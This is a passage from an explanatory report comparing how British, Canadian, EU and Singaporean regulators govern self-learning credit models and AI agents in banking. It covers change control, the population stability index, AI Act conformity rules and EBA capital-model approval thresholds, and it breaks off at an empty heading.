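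Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, wrote to the Chancellor in April 2026 that most participants in a separate series of AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. This is not surprising, since the participants were firms that would have to follow such rules. The law firm TLT notes that the Bank and the PRA are keeping their approach under review and may consider further action.

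Getting banks to meet existing expectations may be more urgent than adding new ones. In its priorities for 2026, the Bank of England told deposit takers to prioritise fixing known shortcomings in their model risk management, more than a year after SS1/23 took effect.

The PRA made small amendments to SS1/23 in April 2026. The Bank of England's *LIAF01/26* (2026) clarifies that a firm has 12 months from the first approval of its capital models to meet the expectations. Firms with such approval must now also use SS1/23 to assess how they manage their stress-test models. The amendments did not change the passage on dynamic models.

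### Canada and models that change their own parameters

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, published the final text of *Guideline E-23* on 11 September 2025, according to the law firm DWW. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. DWW says the previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. The new version covers any model that processes data to generate results, whether it relies on statistics, AI or human assumptions.

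E-23 applies to every federally regulated bank and insurer, in proportion to its size, complexity and risk. The guideline would cover the invented bank if it were Canadian. Even the 9% cut-off might count as a model, because it is based on assumptions about profit.

During the consultation, firms asked OSFI whether they could leave out low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT. OSFI kept these uses in scope but let firms rate the risk themselves. A bank can exempt a model with negligible risk from the full controls if the bank has a sound process for approving and tracking exemptions.

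OSFI suggests that a model's risk rating take into account factors such as its level of autonomy and its effects on customers. If a bank uses the same scorecard both to advise loan officers and to refuse applicants automatically, it has good reason to give the automatic version a higher rating. That version would then need more thorough reviews, closer monitoring and approval from someone more senior.

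OSFI expects monitoring to deal with "autonomous re-parametrization", in which a model changes its own parameters. Both dynamic recalibration and continuous learning fit this description. But OSFI's *Guideline E-23* also lists parameter changes among the events that should prompt an independent review. In the accompanying letter, OSFI adds that a bank should obtain approval before it implements a model change. If these provisions are taken literally, a model that updates every night would need a review and an approval each night.

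Firms raised this problem in the consultation, and OSFI replied that each institution should set its own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. The most practical reading is that the bank approves a range in advance, lets the model change within it, and requires a new approval for any change beyond it. OSFI does not spell this out, and a bank could set criteria so loose that its model never needed another approval. The validators should set the criteria, because the business department has an interest in avoiding delays.

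OSFI was less accommodating about outside suppliers. Firms wanted a grace period to validate a supplier's update after it had gone live. OSFI refused, but it allowed banks to have an exceptions policy, under which they can use a model for limited and specific purposes before validation is complete. This resembles the American rule on early use. A bank whose supplier changes a model at short notice can therefore use it lawfully before validating it, but only for those purposes.

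### One bank under three texts

The table shows how each text applies to the invented bank's systems. For the first five rows, we assume that the bank is large enough for SR 26-2 to apply and has PRA approval to use its own capital models.

| | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scorecard | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| 9% cut-off | Probably out of scope | Not a model, but needs documented controls | Possibly in scope |
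| Generative AI that assesses applicants in writing | Out of scope | In scope | In scope |
| Agent that changes repayment dates | Out of scope | Probably in scope | Probably in scope |
| Scorecard that recalibrates itself | In scope, with no specific rule | New tests when changes add up to a material one | The bank's own criteria for a material change |
| The same systems at a small bank | Usually out of scope | Voluntary | In scope, in proportion to risk |

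A bank operating in all three countries could reasonably combine the Canadian scope with the British test for accumulated changes. The EU goes further for some capital models and requires banks to get supervisors' approval before making material changes.

### Controlling changes step by step

Change control is the procedure that determines which version of a model makes real decisions. Suppose a bank lets its scorecard recalibrate once a week. Before the first update, the bank should save an exact copy of the model that the validators examined, including its weights, code, data definitions and cut-offs. This reference version is never updated, so the bank can later run any applicant through it to see what the approved model would have decided.

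The bank then sets a permitted range around the reference, for example by allowing the general level *a* to move by 0.15 in either direction. Someone has to translate that number into decisions before it will mean much to a credit committee. If *a* rises by 0.15, an applicant whose estimate was 7.8% under the reference reaches the 9% cut-off. The software would refuse everyone between 7.8% and 9% whom it would previously have sent to a reviewer. The rise of 0.23 in the first section would have exceeded the range, so a person would have had to approve it.

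The bank should limit the overall result as well as each parameter, because several parameters can move in the same direction while each stays within its range. For example, it could require automatic approvals to stay between 55% and 65% of applications. It should also record the range of incomes, debts and other inputs on which validators tested the reference. SS1/23 treats using a model beyond the data it was fitted to as an additional risk. A self-learning model can extend its own data a little every week, so the bank needs a fixed range for comparison.

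Each weekly update produces a candidate, which must pass tests before promotion, the point at which it starts making decisions. Software can run most of the tests:

- Do predicted and actual defaults match within each risk band as well as overall?
- Does the candidate rank borrowers at least as well as the reference does?
- Have approval rates changed for particular groups, such as young or self-employed applicants?
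- Does it still handle a set of difficult files correctly?

If a candidate fails, a validator reviews it and the old version stays in use. The bank should also replace the test data regularly. If it tests 52 candidates a year on the same borrowers, some will pass because they happen to suit those borrowers.

The next step is parallel running, in which the candidate assesses new applications without affecting them. Over a month it would process 10,000 applications. If its decisions differ from the live version's on 300 of them, reviewers can study those files and see whom the update would help or harm. They still won't know which version is right, because defaults can take a year to appear.

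The bank can find this out by testing both versions on older loans that neither was trained on. Suppose the live version predicts 120 defaults among 6,000 such loans, the candidate predicts 150, and 147 borrowers actually defaulted. If the live version were right and defaults were independent, 147 or more would occur only about once in 100 tries. The candidate's overall predicted default rate is therefore probably more accurate.

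OSFI considers parallel runs an effective way to move from one model to its replacement. A month-long parallel run for every weekly update is impractical, however, because four or five candidates would be running at once. The bank could require a parallel run only when a candidate differs by at least a set amount from the last version that had one.

If a new version breaches a limit after it goes live, the software should automatically return to an earlier version. Staff can then use the record of versions to recheck the faulty version's decisions. OSFI expects banks to keep retired models for a set period as a possible fallback.

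The earlier version may no longer suit current conditions, however. If defaults really have risen, its estimates will be too low. The bank can reduce this risk by temporarily widening the referral band, provided it has enough reviewers for the additional cases.

Some events should lead to a full revalidation. OSFI's triggers include poor performance, significant changes in the data and scheduled reviews. A bank with a self-learning model should add two more triggers: the model's total drift from its reference version, and repeated automatic returns to an earlier version. Three returns in three months suggest that the fault lies in the update process, and another update from the same process won't fix it.

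### The population stability index

Banks often measure how much a set of applicants or scores has changed with the population stability index. They divide the scores into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band with the earlier share:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a* / *e*)

Here *e* is a band's earlier share and *a* is its current share (not the model's general level, which is also written *a*). Suppose a bank sorts credit card applicants into three bands by estimated risk.

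| Estimated risk | Earlier share (*e*) | Current share (*a*) | (*a* − *e*) ln(*a* / *e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Medium | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.130 |

No band can lower the total, because (*a* − *e*) and ln(*a* / *e*) always have the same sign. The logarithm gives more weight to large proportional changes. A band that grows from 1% to 6% adds 0.090, whereas one that grows from 50% to 55% adds only 0.005. The formula doesn't work if a band is empty in either period, so the bank has to merge that band with a neighbour.

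Many credit analysts regard a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift, so 0.13 would call for a closer look. These thresholds are conventions, and none of the three supervisors' texts prescribes them. The interpretation of a value also depends on sample size. With ten equal bands, chance alone would produce an average index of around 0.15 for 60 current applicants, but almost zero for 10,000.

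The index measures the size of a shift but not its direction or cause. If the shares moved back from 35/45/20 to 20/50/30, the index would again be 0.13. It also does not measure repayment, so it could stay at zero while defaults doubled.

When a self-learning model's scores shift, the cause may be a change in the applicants or in the model. The frozen reference helps separate the two. For example, it might sort the current applicants into shares of 22/50/28. Compared with the original 20/50/30, the index is only 0.003, so the applicants have hardly changed. If the live version sorts the same people into shares of 35/45/20, the index between the two versions is 0.093. Most of the shift therefore comes from the model, which now rates many more people as low-risk. A bank that relied on the usual threshold of 0.1 would nevertheless take no action.

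### Small steps that add up

Small weekly increases in credit card limits can each pass a bank's checks but add up to a large increase. Suppose limits average £2,000, a self-learning system raises them by 1% a week, and the bank blocks only weekly changes of more than 2%. After 26 weeks, the average limit would be about £2,590, or 29.5% higher (1.01²⁶ ≈ 1.295). Defaults caused by the higher limits may not have appeared by then.

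Suppose the bank adds a rule that a cumulative change of more than 10% needs a review. If it compares each version with the one from four weeks earlier, it will see growth of only about 4% and never start a review. If it looks back 13 weeks, the change will pass 10% in week 10, so the length of the period in the PRA's expectation matters. But even 13 weeks is too short if the average grows by 0.5% a week. The bank would never see a change of more than 6.7%, even though the limits would rise by almost 30% in a year. Comparing each version with the frozen reference would trigger a review in week 20.

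The reference protects the bank only if the software can't replace it. Suppose each time the limits have grown by more than 10%, the software runs its tests, finds no problem and makes the current version the new reference. If the limits grew by 1% a week, this would happen in weeks 10 and 20, and the average limit would still be 29.5% higher after 26 weeks. Only the validators should be able to change the reference, and they should keep the original for comparison.

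An average can also stay the same while individual customers' limits change a lot. If the system raised the limit from £2,000 to £2,600 for half the customers and cut it to £1,400 for the other half, the average would remain £2,000. The bank would notice the change if it used both the live version and the reference to calculate limits for the same customers, then counted how many limits differed by more than 10%.

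## European rules for credit models that learn: the AI Act and bank capital law

An EU bank that retrains a credit model may have to follow two sets of rules that treat retraining differently. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the bank can plan a model's future changes, assess the plan once and let the model change within it. Under capital law, which sets the minimum capital a bank must have, the bank must report every recalibration of a model used to calculate that minimum to its supervisor, and some changes need approval first.

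### One model with two uses

Suppose a German bank has lent €2 billion to 200,000 consumers. A single model estimates each person's probability of default. The bank uses the estimate to approve or refuse applications and to calculate the capital it needs for the loans it has made.

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lists AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider of a listed system can sometimes avoid the high-risk duties by showing that the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scoring does. The listing excludes AI that detects financial fraud. According to the Act's preamble, AI used to calculate banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk either.

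| Use of AI | AI Act | Capital law |
|---|---|---|
| Approving or refusing consumer loans | High-risk | Estimates used for capital must also play an essential role in lending |
| Calculating capital | Not high-risk | Supervisors must give permission |
| Detecting fraud | Not high-risk | Normally not covered |
| Assessing companies for loans | Not listed | Permission needed if the bank also uses the estimates for capital |

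The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, so it is debatable whether a plain logistic regression qualifies. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* notes that the question of whether a system qualifies may still arise when a bank combines statistical techniques with adaptive elements or decision-making functions. A bank should assume that the Act covers a scorecard that recalibrates itself.

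### The bank's duties under the AI Act

The AI Act assigns some duties to the provider, which develops a system, and others to the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model has both sets of duties.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, resist relying on it too much, reverse a result and stop the system. It doesn't require a person to judge each application, although Article 22 GDPR may entitle a refused applicant to human intervention. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The experiments with lenders suggest that appointing such people will not by itself remove discrimination.

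The deployer must also monitor the system, tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI to make or support decisions about them, and ensure that its input data are relevant and representative. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months is short for credit, since a borrower approved in January may default in December. A bank that wants to learn why its model approved a loan should keep the log until it knows how the loan turned out.

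Banks can meet some of these duties through their existing governance. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law counts under the Act as having met the deployer's duty to monitor. A similar provision covers most of the quality management system required of providers, but not risk management, monitoring after launch or serious incident reporting.

This saves banks from running two control systems. However, bank governance exists mainly to keep the bank sound. A monthly report could show that predicted and actual defaults match while refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled. The Act partly addresses this by requiring banks to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a credit model. The bank has to state which groups the model is likely to affect, how it could harm them and what the bank will do if that harm occurs.

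The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for EU banks, compared the Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. Hogan Lovells reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions, but warns that the two sets of rules don't fit together seamlessly. A bank may have to do much of the work twice to comply with both. For example, when a bank updates a credit model, its capital supervisor wants to know how the new version affects risk estimates, while the AI Act requires the bank to consider the effect on applicants' rights.

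### When a model influences its own data

Article 15 of the AI Act deals with feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after they go into use. The provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data the system uses later.

Refusals cause one such loop, since refused applicants leave no repayment record. Prices can cause another. Suppose the model predicts that 4% of a group of borrowers will default, when only 2% would do so on the bank's standard terms. The bank therefore charges them 11% interest instead of 8%, which adds about €15 a month to the instalments on a five-year loan of €10,000. If the extra cost raises their default rate to 2.5%, the next version of the model will learn from that figure. Retraining corrects most of the original error, but the model now treats the remaining half a percentage point, which the higher price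 caused, as part of the borrowers' own risk.

The bank can reduce this effect by including the interest rate among the model's inputs, so that the model can separate the borrower's own risk from the risk added by an expensive loan. Offering the standard rate to a small random sample of the group would give better evidence, because the bank could see how they repay on normal terms.

### Changes planned in advance

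A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes into use. The provider of a credit model carries out this check itself and must repeat it after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

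The bank could therefore document a weekly recalibration, using the permitted range, tests and frozen reference version described in the previous section. The plan would not normally cover adding a new data source or replacing the algorithm.

Article 43 does not limit how broad a plan may be. But the documentation must also explain how the system will keep complying as it changes, which is difficult if almost anything may change. If only the model's general level can move, the bank can test the highest and lowest permitted values. But if 20 weights can each move between two limits, there are more than a million combinations of extreme values (2²⁰). The bank would have to limit the results instead, for example by rejecting any version that changes more than 3% of the decisions on a fixed set of applications.

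The main weakness of this arrangement is that the bank both writes the plan and judges whether it is good enough. A supervisor may not look at the plan until something has gone wrong.

A bank that buys its model from a supplier should ask for the supplier's plan before retraining the model. If the retraining counts as a substantial modification, the Act treats the bank as the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

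### The new start date

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for credit models to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Some parts of the Act already apply. banking.vision's *High risk AI in banking* explains that the German supervisor BaFin now checks whether firms use prohibited AI practices and whether they tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

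A system already in use when the high-risk duties start in December 2027 will be subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Banks therefore have a reason to launch new models before then and leave the design alone afterwards. Ordinary retraining on fresh data probably isn't a significant change in design, but replacing a logistic regression with a neural network almost certainly is. It would be harder to judge whether a model that keeps altering its own structure has changed significantly.

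The Commission has to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk and on what counts as a substantial modification. It missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the high-risk guidelines. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards, and a provider that follows them can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. The two bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, which was a main reason for postponing the duties. It is unclear how many of these guidelines and standards will be final by December 2027. A bank planning a self-learning model has to decide for itself which changes are maintenance and which are substantial modifications, and may have to revise its plan later.

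### How an estimate becomes capital

Under the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), a bank can calculate its capital for credit risk with percentages set by law. If its supervisor gives permission under Article 143, it can instead use its own estimates, an method known as the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area.

For ordinary consumer loans, the regulation turns the bank's estimates into a capital charge *K* for each euro lent:

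*K* = *LGD* × [N((G(*PD*) + √*R* × G(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − *PD*]

*PD* is the probability of default, and *LGD* is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. *R*, which the regulation defines as a function of *PD*, measures how much borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time. N is the standard normal distribution function and G is its inverse. The formula estimates losses in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years, then subtracts the losses the bank expects in an average year. Dividing *K* by 8%, the basic minimum capital ratio, gives the loan's risk weight, and multiplying that by the amount of the loan gives its risk-weighted exposure.

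Suppose, for simplicity, that the German bank estimates a 2% default risk for every borrower and expects to lose 60% of a loan after a default. *R* is then about 9.5% and *K* is 6.2%, so the risk weight is 77%. On €2 billion of loans, the bank needs at least €124 million of capital. If a retrained model halves the estimated risk to 1%, the minimum falls to €98 million. The bank can then use the other €26 million to make more loans or pay dividends, although its existing loans and borrowers are the same. Supervisors want to examine such a change before the bank benefits from it.

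### Human judgement and overrides

Article 174 of the CRR requires a bank with permission to use its own model to combine it with human judgement. People must review the model's results, look for errors caused by its weaknesses and take account of relevant information it does not consider. The bank must document how it combines their judgement with the model's results. This review is narrower than the oversight in the AI Act, because the reviewers check whether the risk estimates are right, not whether the bank treats applicants fairly.

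Article 172 has stricter rules on overrides than most lenders would probably adopt by choice. The bank must set out in advance when a person may override the model's inputs or outputs and who may approve it. It must record every override and the person responsible. It must later analyse how the affected borrowers performed, both overall and for each responsible person.

For example, an employee might move 300 borrowers from a grade with an estimated risk of 4% to one with 2%. Each move reduces the capital for a €10,000 loan by about €75. If 11 of the 300 default within a year, the actual rate is 3.7%, close to the model's original estimate. If the true risk were 2%, 11 or more defaults would occur only about 4% of the time. The bank should then examine this employee's other overrides and consider restoring the original grades.

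### Which changes need approval

The current rules on changes to capital models date from 2014. The EBA proposed a major revision on 30 March 2026 in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026). It notified the Commission of the draft the same day, according to its *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). The 2014 rules remain in force until a new version adopted by the Commission takes effect.

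Both versions sort changes into three classes. A bank needs approval for a material change. It must notify its supervisor of some less important changes at least two months before using them, which gives the supervisor time to object. It can report the rest afterwards, at least once a year under the draft.

The draft relies more on numbers than the 2014 rules do. A change is material if it reduces the bank's total risk-weighted exposure for credit by at least 1.5%, or that of the loans the model covers by at least 15%. A reduction of at least 5% for those loans requires two months' notice. The table applies these thresholds to the German bank, assuming its total risk-weighted exposure for credit is €30 billion and it has retrained its model only to add the latest year of data.

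| New estimated default risk | Risk weight | Minimum capital | Change in risk-weighted exposure | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 61% | €98m | −21% | Obtain approval |
| 1.6% | 73% | €116m | −6% | Give two months' notice |
| 1.8% | 75% | €120m | −3% | Report afterwards |
| 3.0% | 84% | €134m | +8% | Report afterwards |

The thresholds count only reductions. If the retrained model raises its estimate from 2% to 3%, the bank needs more capital and its supervisor has little reason to delay the change. But the bank could then refuse loans to thousands of applicants. Capital law isn't designed to protect them, so an update that is minor for the capital supervisor can be important under the AI Act.

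Some changes need approval whatever their effect on capital. They include switching between a simple linear model, a simple non-linear one and a more complex one such as a random forest or neural network. A change that fundamentally alters how the model ranks borrowers or spreads them across risk grades also needs approval. The bank chooses how to measure the size of such a change and where to set the limit, so supervisors will have to watch for limits set too high for any update to reach.

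The draft relaxes other rules. A bank would no longer need approval to change its method for overrides, or to recalibrate after improving its data quality, unless the change crossed a numerical threshold. It would normally have to give two months' notice instead.

### What happens when the model retrains

A bank changes its model when it uses new defaults to re-estimate the model's weights, even if the method stays the same. If a customer's salary falls and her estimated risk rises from 2% to 3%, the bank is only applying the approved model to new data. The EBA makes this distinction explicitly in its draft.

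Under the draft, a bank that only adds the latest observations once a year can usually report the update afterwards. A re-estimation that goes beyond this requires two months' notice. Suppose the German bank wants to update its capital model every week. By the time the notice period for one version ended, the bank would have trained eight more. It could send a notification every week and always use a version that was two months old, but that would defeat the purpose of weekly learning. For each of the 52 updates a year, it would also have to document the reason, the internal approval and the effect on capital, and have someone independent review how it classified the update.

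The bank can't avoid approval by making each step small, because the draft forbids banks from splitting a material change into several less important ones and requires them to assess modifications of the same nature together. If each weekly update reduced risk-weighted exposure by 0.4%, the total reduction would pass 5% in week 13 and 15% in week 41. The draft does not specify a period after which the count starts again. It allows a bank to divide a change that takes more than a year to introduce, but the bank must notify its supervisor of the plan.

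During the consultation, some respondents asked for lighter treatment of routine recalibration and warned that the rules might deter banks from developing machine learning. The EBA refused, replying that credit risk, unlike market risk, is not supposed to change often, so a model's parameters should generally be stable. A break in economic conditions, the bank's processes or its data might justify an update, but a bank that updates its model frequently should analyse the reasons in detail.

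### When a model has become a different one

A model can change completely without crossing the numerical thresholds if the total stays the same. Suppose last year's and this year's versions both put a borrower's risk of default at 2%, but last year's relied mainly on her income and this year's relies mainly on her spending. The bank's capital requirement is the same, but the validators' earlier conclusions may no longer hold.

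*Machine learning in risk models* (2021), by BaFin and the Bundesbank, the German central bank, compares retraining with the recalibration of traditional models. When a bank recalibrates a traditional model of counterparty risk (the risk that the other side of a financial contract fails to pay), the supervisors generally treat this as maintenance, because the relationship between inputs and outputs keeps its basic form. But retraining a neural network can change its structure, such as the number of layers. Even after a small market movement, the new version may weight its inputs so differently that supervisors would have to treat it as a changed model.

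The two authorities did not set a general rule for deciding when this has happened. They expect banks to justify frequent adaptation thoroughly. They want to assess a bank's methods of maintaining a model when they first approve the model, and to be able to trace later maintenance so that they notice when many small changes have produced a new model.

*Machine learning in risk models* (2022), BaFin and Bundesbank's summary of the replies, reports that some respondents wanted a much looser definition of a model change. They argued that training a model, including tuning its hyperparameters, is part of using it and should not count. One proposed counting only changes to the learning process. The AI Act takes a similar approach for planned changes, but the EBA's draft does not.

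The dispute had little practical effect at the time. Banks and insurers reported hardly any machine learning in their capital models, though some used it to challenge traditional ones. Insurers did not expect to retrain risk models more often than before. These replies are more than four years old, but they suggest slow approval was not the only reason firms weren't using continuously learning capital models.

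### From the EBA's papers to the ECB's guide

The EBA opened its own discussion of machine learning in capital models in 2021 and published a follow-up report in 2023. Finbridge's *Künstliche Intelligenz im IRB Bereich* lists both among the texts that German banks should consider. The German Banking Industry Committee (GBIC), which represents the country's banks, told the EBA that machine learning is not inherently more complex than traditional methods and that complexity depends on the individual application. That is fair, since a small decision tree is easier to follow than a regression with 80 inputs. But the models banks most want to adopt, such as gradient boosting with hundreds of trees, are usually more complex. The EBA's 2026 view that parameters should be stable follows from its 2023 report.

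On 28 July 2025 the ECB published a revised guide to internal models that clarifies how banks may use machine learning in them (ECB, 2025). The ECB said the industry had asked for this clarification. The guide sets out how the ECB understands and intends to apply existing law, and does not create new law. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), a new section is meant to ensure that models using machine learning are adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity.

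The German bank would therefore need more than a slightly more accurate ranking of borrowers to justify replacing its logistic regression with a neural network, because the ECB could reasonably ask why the bank wanted a model that was so much harder to check. The EBA's draft would also require the bank to get approval for the switch, even if its capital stayed the same.

### Why banks retrain periodically

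Together, these rules make annual retraining much easier than continuous learning for a capital model. The bank can collect a year of new defaults, train one new version and have validators test it before it goes into use. Its supervisor can then see which version produced the capital figure for a particular date.

The bank also gains little accuracy from weekly updates. Capital estimates have to reflect the long-run average default rate, and one new week is only 0.2% of a ten-year data period.

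Weekly updates could be more useful for lending, for instance when a large local employer closes. The bank might freeze the capital version for a year and let the lending version recalibrate within a plan documented under the AI Act. BaFin and the Bundesbank accept that banks have more freedom to retrain models that do not determine minimum capital, provided they can justify how often they retrain them.

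There are limits to how far the two versions can differ, though. The CRR allows a bank to use different estimates for capital and for internal purposes if the difference is reasonable and documented. But the capital estimates must still play an essential role in lending and risk management, so that a bank can't report one assessment of its borrowers to its supervisor and lend on the basis of another. If the capital version estimated a typical applicant's probability of default at 2% and the lending version estimated it at 2.3% because of recent lay-offs, the bank could explain the gap. If the two versions led to different approval decisions for a third of applicants, it would be hard to argue that the capital version still mattered to lending.

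The bank could run a learning version in the background, without letting it change the bank's capital, and compare it with the approved version every month. If the gap between the two grew, the bank would know that it should retrain early and could use the comparison to help explain why to its supervisor.

### Slow approval against stable figures

Banks complain that slow approval keeps outdated models in use, and the EBA largely agrees. In its consultation, which drew 18 responses, stakeholders reported that approval for banks under ECB supervision had sometimes taken several years. The EBA acknowledged that the number of material changes had strained supervisors' resources and delayed improvements to models, and that banks' requests had taken up time supervisors needed to investigate their own concerns. The EBA has no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems, so its account is stronger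 evidence than the banks' complaints alone.

Supervisors argue that capital figures should be stable and open to review. Suppose the German bank's default rate averaged 2% for nine years and rises to 3% in the tenth, during a recession. The ten-year average is 2.1%, so the bank needs only slightly more capital. A model that learned only from the latest year would estimate 3%, and the bank's minimum capital would rise by about €10 million, just when investors were least willing to provide money. After a good year, the same model would lower the minimum, which would encourage the bank to lend more.

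This is a good argument for long-run averages, but not for making a bank wait years for approval, because the averaging rule would keep the figure stable even if supervisors answered within a month. The better argument for prior approval is that banks profit from low estimates. A bank free to choose when to retrain could do so after good years and wait after bad ones, and its supervisor would struggle to prove why.

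The EBA's draft is a reasonable compromise. It requires approval mainly for large reductions in capital and fundamental changes to a model, and lets banks make most corrections that increase capital without waiting for approval. The EBA considered relying on the numerical thresholds alone, which would have cut the number of changes classed as material by about 70%. It rejected this because a redesigned model may have little effect on capital today but a large one at another stage of the business cycle. The EBA was more willing to accept fewer approvals because there are already floors on banks' estimates and total capital.

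Approval may also become faster. The EBA notes that the ECB published an update on streamlining its process on the same day as the draft. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026), the EBA's changes aim to reduce undue delays. Banks that want to introduce machine learning would benefit most from a faster process, because they will still need approval to replace a simple model with a complex one.

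Neither reform would let a capital model learn continuously. Supervisors could allow more learning and still control the figures by approving a retraining method together with a permitted range for its results. They could, for example, let the German bank retrain every quarter as long as its risk-weighted exposure stayed within 3% of the figure from a frozen reference version. BaFin and the Bundesbank want to assess maintenance methods at the first approval, which would be a step towards this. The EBA, however, maintains that a bank must assess any update to a capital model under the rules on model changes.

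## Singapore's guidelines and runtime checks for AI agents

Rules on model changes control which version of a model a bank may use. They do less to control AI agents, because an agent can still send money to the wrong company even if its model version passed every test. A bank therefore also has to check each action before the agent takes it.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They set out what MAS expects of every financial institution. *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper that MAS produced with banks and technology companies and published on 3 July 2026, proposes checks after an agent makes a decision and before it is carried out. Firms do not have to adopt it.

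### What MAS expects of every institution

Singapore's guidelines cover all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The American model risk guidance excludes agents.

Institutions must meet Sections 3 and 4 of the MAS guidelines from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*, Sections 3 and 4 cover the responsibilities of the board and senior managers, and how a firm identifies its AI and rates the risks, while Sections 5 and 6 cover controls, such as human oversight and testing, and the staff and infrastructure they need. A bank could therefore list a payments agent and rate it as high-risk a year before MAS expects human oversight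 of that agent to meet the guidelines.

The list, or inventory, must include each system's approved modes of use, its training data and the people accountable for it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The approved mode matters for agents because a bank can change what an agent is allowed to do without changing the software. For example, if an agent drafts payments for an employee to approve and the bank later lets it send them, the bank should record the new use as a separate entry with its own risk rating.

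That rating must account for how much harm poor performance could do and how much autonomy the bank has given the AI. MAS expects stricter controls where AI has a high impact on customers, as in credit decisions. The draft guidelines named impact, complexity and reliance as the factors in the rating, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). An agent that sends payments would probably rate higher than one that drafts them, because the bank relies on it more.

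The controls include monitoring and change management. An agent can change in more ways than a credit model can. Its supplier may replace the underlying language model, a developer may rewrite its instructions, or an employee may connect it to a new tool. Some agents also store notes from past tasks and use them in later ones, which makes them self-learning systems even if the language model never changes. A bank should decide in advance which of these changes require new tests. It should always run new tests when an agent that could only read balances gains a tool that moves money.

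Banks can find practical detail in the AI Risk Management Toolkit that MAS announced on 20 March 2026. A consortium of 24 financial firms and other partners developed it. The toolkit includes a handbook on putting risk management into practice and covers traditional, generative and agentic AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026).

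### How the draft changed

MAS consulted on the guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities and financial firms in Asia, strongly supported the objective of promoting responsible AI while protecting consumers and financial stability. The questions that respondents raised about the details are more informative than support for the objective.

The draft proposed dedicated cross-functional oversight at institutions with material exposure to AI risk, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*. Respondents asked whether they could use their existing governance structures. The final version does not require a dedicated AI committee if a firm's existing structures provide adequate oversight and coordination. This is a sensible concession, since a new committee takes up time and may not bring in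 anyone who understands the systems.

They also asked whether basic policies would be enough for ordinary tools. MAS agreed that they would be where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, such as in drafting e-mails or summarising internal meetings. A basic policy might simply forbid staff from entering confidential information.

MAS was firmer about AI that firms obtain from others, including AI embedded in other products, which respondents had asked about. An institution remains accountable for any AI in the services it delivers, whoever built it. If it cannot reduce the risk to a level it has decided to accept, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. A small bank that gets its agents from a supplier may have little power to make the supplier fix a problem, so it needs a realistic way to operate without those agents.

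The draft timetable allowed 12 months for everything, but the final text allows 24 months for the controls in Sections 5 and 6.

### The standing of SAFR

SAFR came out of BuildFin.ai, an MAS programme for developing AI jointly with industry. Eight industry members, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, contributed to the 22-page paper, according to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026). Boksic's employer, Treblle, sells software that monitors traffic between programs, so he has a commercial reason to stress how much monitoring SAFR requires.

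Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate future guidance. Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it. It argues that MAS's AI frameworks start as voluntary work with industry and become expectations, beginning with MAS's 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency.

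The pattern is plausible, but eight years passed between those principles and the guidelines. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. If parts of SAFR become expectations, it will most likely be through that consultation.

SAFR responds to a gap in how banks control AI. Validators test a model before launch and auditors examine its results later, but nobody checks an action when the agent proposes it. According to the paper, humans cannot review every action because agents make too many decisions too quickly. Akka, which sells software for agents, quotes this passage in *Industries — Financial Services*.

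### From proposal to recorded decision

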